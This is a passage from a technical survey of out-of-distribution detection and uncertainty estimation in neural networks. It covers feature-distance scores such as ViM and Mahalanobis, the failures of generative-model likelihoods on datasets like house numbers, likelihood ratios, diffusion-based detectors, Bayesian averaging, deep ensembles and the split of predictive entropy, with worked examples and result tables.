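Their method finds the *principal subspace*, the set of directions in which the training features vary most. Any feature vector splits into a part inside this subspace and a remainder r outside it, which is usually small for familiar images. The length of r, multiplied by a constant α, becomes the logit of an invented extra class, "unfamiliar". Wang and colleagues choose α so that this extra logit is on average as large as the largest real logit on training images. The softmax probability of the extra class is the OOD score, and it ranks inputs in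 the same order as

α‖r‖ − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The second term is the log-sum-exp from the energy score. If two photographs both have the original logits (4, 1, 0), any score based only on those logits is the same for both. But if α is 4 and their remainders have lengths of 0.5 and 2, the extra logits are 2 and 8, and the "unfamiliar" class gets probabilities of 0.11 and 0.98.

For one large image classifier, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.91 on four out-of-distribution image sets, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method. In Müller and Hein's comparison, its average FPR95 was 41.9%, which was lower (better) than that of nearest neighbours but higher than that of the normalised Mahalanobis score.

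### What a detector has to store

The methods need very different amounts of memory. The table gives rough figures for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and about a million training images.

| Score | Kept from the training data | Labels needed? | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One average per class, one covariance matrix | Yes | 6.2 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall average and covariance | Yes | 10.4 million |
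| Mahalanobis++ | As for Mahalanobis, from normalised features | Yes | 6.2 million |
| Nearest neighbours | Every normalised feature vector | No | About 2 billion |
| ViM | The principal subspace, an offset and α | No | Under 4.2 million |

A nearest-neighbour detector can work with far fewer stored vectors. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 was 54.3%, practically the same as with the full set. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that such a store still has no fixed size and needs upkeep as the reference data change. Their intermediate solution groups similar training images within each class and keeps only the lowest and highest value of each activation in each group. The score is the number of activations that fall outside the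 ranges of the best-fitting group in the predicted class.

### How the network learned its features

How well the same distance formula works depends on how the network was trained. Sun and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 with a *contrastive* loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of images from different classes apart. The nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 38.5% on this network, compared with 54.7% on the first.

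Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on a large image collection, on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score against CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.94. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which had been much better before fine-tuning, was now slightly worse, at 0.93. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions.

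More training can also make the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The DNA classifier's accuracy on test sequences rose from 82% to 86% between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the score's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The relative Mahalanobis score did not show this decline.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether large pretrained models make labels and training on the task unnecessary for good detection. They left the models' weights unchanged and gave the detectors only unlabelled in-distribution examples, in 59 combinations of model and task covering images and text.

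They compared two very different detectors. The first fits one Gaussian to all the features and measures the Mahalanobis distance to its centre, essentially the quantity Ren and colleagues subtract as background. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small network to remove noise from feature vectors and uses it to estimate the slope and curvature of the log density around the input. The table shows both detectors' AUROC on two tasks. The image models belong to the DINOv3 family, which is trained on unlabelled images, and the language models to the Qwen3 family.

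| Model | In-distribution data | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 200 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| DINOv3, base | 200 ImageNet classes | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| DINOv3, large | 200 ImageNet classes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Film-review sentences | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Film-review sentences | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Film-review sentences | 0.95 | 0.95 |

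With the largest models, the choice between the two detectors hardly mattered. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 model reached 0.94, the same score that Ren and colleagues' transformer reached after extra training with labels.

However, larger models were not better on every test. The single Gaussian's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 model to 0.983 with the large one. On the film reviews, BERT, a much older language model, scored 0.965, above all three Qwen3 models. Large pretraining collections may also contain material much like the test's outside examples, in which case the results are weak evidence about performance on inputs that are also new to the pretrained model.

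### Earlier layers

An earlier layer may still hold useful information that the last layer has lost. Lee and colleagues found that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, distances in earlier layers often separated out-of-distribution images from CIFAR-10 images better than distances in the last layer did.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, got a less encouraging result for single layers. In seven kinds of image model, the last layer was usually the best. However, they passed each layer's features through the network's own final step and measured confidence, so their experiment does not test distances. Earlier layers may have done worse because the final step was built for the last layer's features, a problem that distances do not have.

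Averaging the scores of several layers helped some models. The largest gains were for CLIP, which compares images with written class names. One version's average FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0%. Another version's average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but its FPR95 rose on one of the four sets of out-of-distribution images. Averaging barely changed the results for transformers trained on labelled images, and the best combination of layers differed between in-distribution datasets.

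### The training recipe

Even with the same architecture and images, the way a network is trained can change which detector is best. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, such as blending pairs of training images or training on images altered to fool the network.

Average AUROC across the detectors rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original recipe, and then declined slightly. The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the recipe or the detector alone. The kind of outside images accounted for 34%.

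SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy score, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between training recipes. Both SCALE and ReAct performed at or near their best on the original recipe, which researchers usually use when developing detectors. Blending images and other strong regularisation change the activation patterns that these methods rely on. Scores based on distances or on statistics of the features, such as nearest neighbours, generally varied less between recipes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend these scores for networks with unusual training, unless engineers can test several detectors on their own network.

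Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether measurements of a network's features can be used to choose a detector for it. They used eight measures of *neural collapse*, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point during training. From these measures alone, they predicted a shortlist of about eight good detectors for each network. When they fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another, the best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest fixed choice did. On 47 ImageNet models, though, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

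### What the features leave out

All these scores measure how unusual an input is in a feature space learned for another purpose, usually to separate the known classes. A large distance may therefore reflect a difference that does not affect the network's answer. For example, mist in a photograph of a dog might shift its features in a direction along which clear photographs vary little, like the point (0, 2) in the example above, while the network still labels the dog correctly.

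A small distance can be misleading too, because the network may have discarded the property that makes the input unfamiliar. Suppose the cat-dog network separates the animals by their ears and muzzles, and its features do not depend on colour. A bright green dog then has the same features as an otherwise identical brown one. Any score computed from those features must be the same for both dogs, whether it uses a Gaussian, nearest neighbours or a principal subspace. In real networks, the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap only partly, and Li and colleagues examined this overlap with an oracle test. Where the features coincide, a better distance formula cannot help. The detector would need features that depend on colour, from an earlier layer or from a network trained for a broader purpose.

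## What does a probability model of the inputs measure?

A classifier's features can leave out colour if the labels do not depend on it. A *generative model* learns, without labels, to produce new images like those it was trained on, so it has to capture colour and everything else that varies between them. Many generative models also give an estimate p(x) of the probability density of any image x. One can build a simple detector by training such a model on the classifier's training images and rejecting any input whose estimated density is below a threshold.

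### What each kind of model supplies

Most of these models learn by maximising the average *log-likelihood*, log p(x), over the training images, but they differ in how they compute log p(x).

An *autoregressive model*, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and p(x) is the product of the predicted probabilities. A *normalizing flow*, such as Glow, converts the image into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, using only reversible steps. Training makes z resemble draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the image is then

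log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is the Gaussian density and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

An *autoencoder* compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Its usual score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. A *variational autoencoder* also has a probability distribution over codes, so it can approximate p(x).

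A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. A detector can add noise to an input, let the model remove it and measure the reconstruction error. It can also combine the model's performance at several noise levels into an approximate likelihood. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) uses this likelihood to detect when a robot hand has reached a state from which its usual plans are unlikely to work.

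### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and used it to compute the density of photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported densities in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

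| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers have an average log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the CIFAR-10 test images. A detector that rejects low densities would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 images first. A model trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST), at 1.833 bits per dimension, than to clothing, at 2.958. For another model trained on Fashion-MNIST, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports an AUROC of 0.091, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

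Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. A few unusual house numbers did not explain the high average likelihood, since the whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder had the same problem. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood, so the effect depended on which dataset the model was trained on.

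### Why simple images get high densities

Part of the explanation is that house-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Suppose a model describes each pixel value as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which matches its training data. The average log density of any data with mean 0 and variance v is then

−½ log 2π − v/2

For the training data, v is 1. For outside data with v = 0.25, the result is 0.375 *nats* higher per value (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithm is natural), or about 1,150 nats higher over 3,072 values. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation for a simplified version of Glow and found that it predicts higher likelihoods for house numbers whatever parameters the model has learned. They also raised the likelihood of both datasets by moving all the pixels towards grey.

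Another part of the explanation is how flows process images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examined their layers, each of which covers some of the pixels, often in a checkerboard pattern, and predicts them from the rest. More accurate predictions give a higher likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict a covered pixel well without representing what the picture shows. A flow trained on clothing predicted covered pixels just as well in handwritten digits, and large areas of a single colour are the easiest to predict.

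To test this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks that make the predictions so that they could not just copy neighbouring pixels. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but it still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces. The researchers also trained flows on the features of an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels. These flows had an AUROC close to 1 when trained on faces or house numbers, but only 0.73 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers.

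Training does little to prevent such failures, because the log-likelihood depends only on the densities at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with a bounded density and any finite set of outside images, there is another model with the same density at every training image and an arbitrarily high density at the outside images. Which of the two models an engineer gets depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

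*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures to estimation error. Nobody would expect to get an image of a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, so a perfect model would give such images a density of zero. A simple example, similar to one in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), shows how a model can make this kind of error. Suppose half the training values lie close to −1 and half close to 1. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no training values.

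### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

Even a perfect model can have its highest density at a point that its samples practically never come near. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has the log density

log p(x) = −500 log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 1,000, so its log density is about 500 nats lower. Yet nearly all samples lie within about two units of the distance √1000 ≈ 31.6.

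The reason is that there is far more space at larger distances from the origin. Consider two equally thin shells around the origin, one with a radius of 31.6 and the other with half that radius. The density in the smaller shell is e³⁷⁵ (about 10¹⁶³) times higher, but its volume is 2⁹⁹⁹ (about 10³⁰¹) times smaller, so a sample is about 10¹³⁸ times less likely to land there.

The region that contains nearly all the samples is the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers might resemble the origin in this example, with a high density but outside the typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and raises an alarm if

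|−(1/M) Σ_m log p(x_m) − H| > ε

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images, and ε comes from repeated draws of held-out images. The test rejects images whose density is too high or too low.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a model trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images were so similar that the test could not reliably separate them. Using larger batches also requires all images in a batch to come from the same source, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications.

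Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers, but they conclude that generative models have fundamental limitations too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove one of them. Suppose each sample from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian is rotated about the origin until it lies on a single fixed ray. The new samples are completely different, but their distances from the origin are unchanged, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can do better than chance at telling them from the originals. The proof shows that essentially any score that reduces an input to one number, even one based on perfect knowledge of the training distribution, does no better than chance against some other distributions.

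Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also doubt that typicality explains the house-number result, because that explanation requires house numbers to be possible draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are less sure that the two distributions are separate. They argue that even the slightest Gaussian noise in either set of images would make every image possible under that set's distribution, though some would be extremely improbable.

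### Density depends on the coordinates

The main argument of Le Lan and Dinh would apply even if engineers had a perfect model. A density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how the input is written down. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of f(x) in the new coordinates is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose a camera records the brightness of a spot as a number x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. A dark spot with x = 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has density 1.8, so a density threshold would reject the dark spot first. A second camera stores z = x⁴ instead. Its files contain the same information, but the density is now 2x/(4x³), which is 50 for the dark spot and 0.62 for the bright one, so a threshold would reject the bright spot first.

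If the camera stored z = x², the density would be 1 everywhere, and neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could distinguish one spot from another. Le Lan and Dinh explain that a change of coordinates can make practically any continuous distribution uniform. They also prove that, for almost any ranking of the inputs, some choice of coordinates gives densities in that order. Pixel values are one choice of coordinates, which depends on the sensor and the image processing.

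They conclude that a density is not enough to determine what is anomalous without further assumptions. One way to make the assumptions explicit is to divide p(x) by the density of a chosen background. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For example, with a uniform background over x, the ratio is 0.2 for the dark spot and 1.8 for the bright one on all three cameras.

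### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses such a ratio as its score:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The background model learns from training images with added random perturbations. These destroy much of an object's shape but leave general statistics, such as the proportion of black pixels, largely intact. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the method treats each density as a background part times a foreground part. If both models give the background part the same value, it cancels in the ratio of the two densities.

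Suppose the first model assigns a log-likelihood of −200 nats to the background of a handwritten digit and −150 to the digit itself, for a total of −350. It assigns a shirt −600 and −100, for a total of −700, so the digit looks more familiar. If the background model's totals are −290 and −800, subtracting them gives scores of −60 for the digit and 100 for the shirt, so the shirt now correctly looks more familiar. In the actual experiment with clothing and digits, scoring by the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996.

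This success depends on the choice of background. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio widens the average gap between familiar and outside images only if the background model also gives the outside images higher likelihoods. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that an engineer still has to identify the data's background statistics and train a model of them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath add that the ratio is the best possible score when the background matches the actual OOD inputs, but loses some ability to detect others.

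*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) uses an ordinary image compressor instead of training a second model. It subtracts the size of the compressed file from −log₂ p(x), which can be read as the number of bits the generative model would need to store the image. At the rates that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, Glow needs about 7,300 bits for a house number and 10,600 for a CIFAR-10 picture. If the compressor needed 8,000 and 14,000, Glow would use about 700 fewer bits than the compressor on the house number and 3,400 fewer on the CIFAR-10 picture, so the CIFAR-10 picture would count as more familiar. The method assumes that the compressor captures an image's simplicity and little that is specific to the training images.

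### When outside images are easier to reconstruct

Reconstruction error can identify unfamiliar inputs without a density if the model reconstructs familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses reconstruction error in reinforcement learning from recorded data to flag states and actions whose error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show when the assumption fails for diffusion models. For an ideal denoiser, the average error on outside images minus the average error on familiar ones is the sum of two terms:

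error gap = difference in denoising difficulty + mismatch

The mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser made for the wrong distribution, and it is never negative. The first term is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with the denoiser best suited to it. If the outside images are much easier to denoise, this term is negative and can outweigh the mismatch.

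In the earlier example, the training values are close to −1 and 1, and 0 is an outside value. After heavy noise is added, a value carries little information about which group it came from, so the denoiser predicts roughly the average, 0. Its squared error is then about 0 for the outside value and about 1 for the training values. With little noise, the prediction is usually close to the right group, so the error is larger for the outside value than for the training values. The error under heavy noise is misleading, but the denoiser's uncertainty between −1 and 1 is still informative because it is greatest for inputs midway between them.

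*DUO* therefore adds a second measurement. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how strongly an inner layer of the diffusion model responds. The score is a weighted sum of this sensitivity and the reconstruction error, both rescaled using familiar images. Javid and colleagues choose the layer using rotated and flipped training images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, which assumes that a layer sensitive to those changes will also be sensitive to other changes.

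The table compares detectors by AUROC on pairs of datasets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and faces. It shows three of the 12 pairs, with the in-distribution set named first, and the average over all 12. No detector used labels or outside images for tuning. DDPM-OOD uses reconstruction errors, and EigenScore uses the denoiser's uncertainty.

| Score from a diffusion model | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Average |
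|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Likelihood with complexity correction | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| EigenScore | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| DUO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The complexity correction did not help the diffusion model's likelihood. DUO had the best average and took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.5 for EigenScore. In a test with high-resolution photographs of human faces as the familiar images, and animal faces and microscope images as the unfamiliar ones, DUO's average AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.826 for the best earlier detector.

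Similar datasets remain difficult to tell apart. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, DUO's AUROC was 0.66 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.54 for faces. Methods that measure distances between the features of large pretrained image models reach an AUROC of 0.94 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Those models were trained on far more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method, but it suggests that features learned from a large image collection work much better for this task than a good model of a small one.

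### From unusual inputs to errors

A generative model trained separately from the classifier has no information about the classifier's task, so a low density or a high reconstruction error, like a large feature distance, does not necessarily mean that the classifier's answer is wrong. Reconstructions can still help people investigate a failure, because they show which part of an image is unusual. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used them to locate the anomalies that had caused another model to outline the liver incorrectly.

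A generative model's score can be more closely related to errors when the same model performs the task. Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, trained a diffusion model to simulate magnetised fluids forwards and backwards in time. The model simulates some steps forwards and then the same number backwards, and the score is the difference between the starting state and the state it returns to. This score detected a type of flow absent from the training data with an AUROC of 0.98. On new simulations like those in the training data, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.91 and 0.98 for a fixed number of steps.

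A small difference does not guarantee an accurate simulation, because the forward and backward errors could cancel. To turn the score into an estimate of the error, Scheinker had to fit a second model to simulations with known answers. That model's estimates were within a factor of 1.14 of the true error in 68% of cases.

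## What does disagreement between networks measure?

Many different networks can fit the same training data. Suppose all the cats in the training photographs are small and all the dogs are large. One network might learn to tell them apart by size and another by ear shape, and both would label every training photograph correctly. For a photograph of a very large cat, the first might give "cat" a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Several methods treat such disagreement as a sign that the training data do not determine the answer.

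### Averaging over networks

The Bayesian approach replaces a single trained network with a probability distribution over networks. Write w for a network's weights and D for the training data. The engineer chooses a *prior* p(w), which describes how plausible each set of weights is before any training. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, which favours weights that fit the data:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

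The prediction for an input x is then an average over all networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

If the size network and the ear network are the only candidates and are equally probable, the average probability of "cat" for the large cat is 0.5. If someone then labels that photograph "cat" and adds it to the training data, the ear network's posterior probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because it gave that label a probability of 0.9 and the size network gave it 0.1. The average for an identical photograph becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

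Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the approximations. The most accurate ones draw many sets of weights from the posterior by simulation, which takes a great deal of computation. Researchers have used them as a reference and found that the results of less demanding methods often differ substantially from the true posterior.

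Dropout, a common training technique, sets randomly chosen activations to zero to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but in *Monte Carlo dropout*, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, they leave it on, run each input through the network k times and average the softmax values. Each random pattern of zeros in effect gives a slightly different network.

A *deep ensemble* consists of several separately trained copies of a network. The copies start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different random batches, so they usually end up with different solutions. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses ten copies. An ensemble has no explicit posterior, but Li and colleagues note that its average often approximates the Bayesian average relatively accurately.

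The *Laplace approximation* starts from one trained network with weights w* and measures how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from w*. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*, the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. This Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the data hardly constrain the weights there. The last-layer version applies the approximation only to the weights that turn features into logits.

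A Bayesian last layer can also limit the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. Each sampled last layer gives an input a different gap between the cat and dog logits. As the input moves away from the training data, the standard deviation of this gap across samples grows as fast as its mean. A roughly constant share of the samples therefore still predicts the other class, so the averaged probability does not approach one.

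The table gives the approximate compute and memory needed, where m is the amount needed to run or store one network, d is the amount needed for its last layer, and k is the number of networks or samples.

| Method | Networks to train | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | m | m |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | mk | m |
| Deep ensemble | k | mk | mk |
| Last-layer Laplace, sampled | 1 | m + d(k − 1) | m plus the Gaussian |

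The last layer of a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes has about two million weights, so the full covariance matrix of a Gaussian over those weights would have about four trillion entries. Practical versions approximate this matrix with much smaller ones.

### One network instead of many

An *evidential network* outputs a distribution over class probabilities in a single run, which avoids the need to run several networks. For two classes, it returns two positive numbers that define a Dirichlet distribution. The outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each class an average probability of 0.5. With (1, 1), every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, while (50, 50) puts nearly all the weight close to 0.5. Larger numbers represent stronger evidence, and the right strength is hard to learn from photographs that each have only one label.

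*Distance-aware networks* are instead designed to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the training examples in feature space. *Spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs, which in practice helps to preserve distances. SNGP combines spectral normalisation with an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features, and DDU combines it with a density model of the features, much like the one in the Mahalanobis detector.

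Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared such methods on regression tasks with known uncertainty. A version of SNGP was one of the two best of the 17 methods, while an evidential network was one of the two worst. Adding spectral normalisation to four other methods that use a single network's features raised their rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. Spectral normalisation made no difference to ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

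### Splitting the entropy

Once there are several sets of probabilities for an input, a detector can compute the entropy of their average, called the *predictive entropy*. To separate the part that comes from disagreement, let p_m be the prediction of member m, M the number of members and p̄ their average. Substituting the average for the first p̄(y) in the entropy gives

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) · log p̄(y) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) · log p̄(y)

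Now write log p̄(y) as log p_m(y) − log(p_m(y) / p̄(y)). The sum splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) · log(p_m(y) / p̄(y))

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of two parts. The first is the *expected entropy*, which is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The second is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes it as a measure of how much the prediction would change if we knew which weights were correct.

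Two pairs of predictions for "cat" and "dog" illustrate the split, in nats:

| Members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them. In the usual interpretation, which *JUCAL* (2026) explains, the first pair mainly indicates *epistemic uncertainty*, which more training data could remove. The second indicates *aleatoric uncertainty*, which would remain even with more data, as with the curled-up animal whose face is hidden.

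The large cat's label shows why more data should help in the first case. It raises the ear network's posterior probability to 0.9, which lowers the predictive entropy for an identical photograph from 0.693 to 0.471. The expected entropy stays at 0.325, so the mutual information falls from 0.368 to 0.146. In the second case, both networks gave the true label a probability of 0.5, so the label does not change their posterior probabilities or the prediction. Someone with a limited labeling budget would therefore label the first photograph.

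### Ensembles on corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the most influential early comparison of these methods, tested whether predictions stay calibrated when the inputs change. It evaluated the averaged predictions rather than the split. The methods were ordinary softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and *variational inference*, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight. The paper also tested dropout and variational inference in the last layer only.

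Covariate shift was created in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
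|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption intensified. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its error rose sharply under stronger corruption because it sets the temperature using clean validation images. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift and had the lowest calibration error under strong shift. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage.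 Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

The results were less consistent on data other than photographs. Variational inference was the best method for rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger tasks. In a test with 37 million records of online advertisements, they simulated distribution shift by randomly replacing categories. Ensembles usually ranked the records better than the other methods, but their median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than an ordinary network's 0.097. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085.

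### Later comparisons

Ensembles have remained hard to outperform. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on three datasets that require a network to outline objects, and deep ensembles consistently performed best. It recommends an ensemble of ordinary softmax networks unless the task requires a generative model.

The benefit of averaging doesn't always extend to mutual information. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on at most 5,000 images and drew 500 sets of weights from each approximate posterior. The table shows the AUROC of three scores for networks trained on 5,000 images.

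| Familiar images | Outside images | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

On the digits, both Bayesian scores were much better than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, predictive entropy was about as good as the ordinary score, while mutual information was far worse. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and their prior was centred on those weights. A narrow prior keeps the sampled networks similar, which may be why their disagreement was uninformative.

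### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

In 2022, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* reported that the two estimates interact, though ensembles separated them best. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) made a much stronger case against the split in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, and the expected entropy and the mutual information had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all of them. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Images with a high value of one tended to have a high value of the other, so the second number added little.

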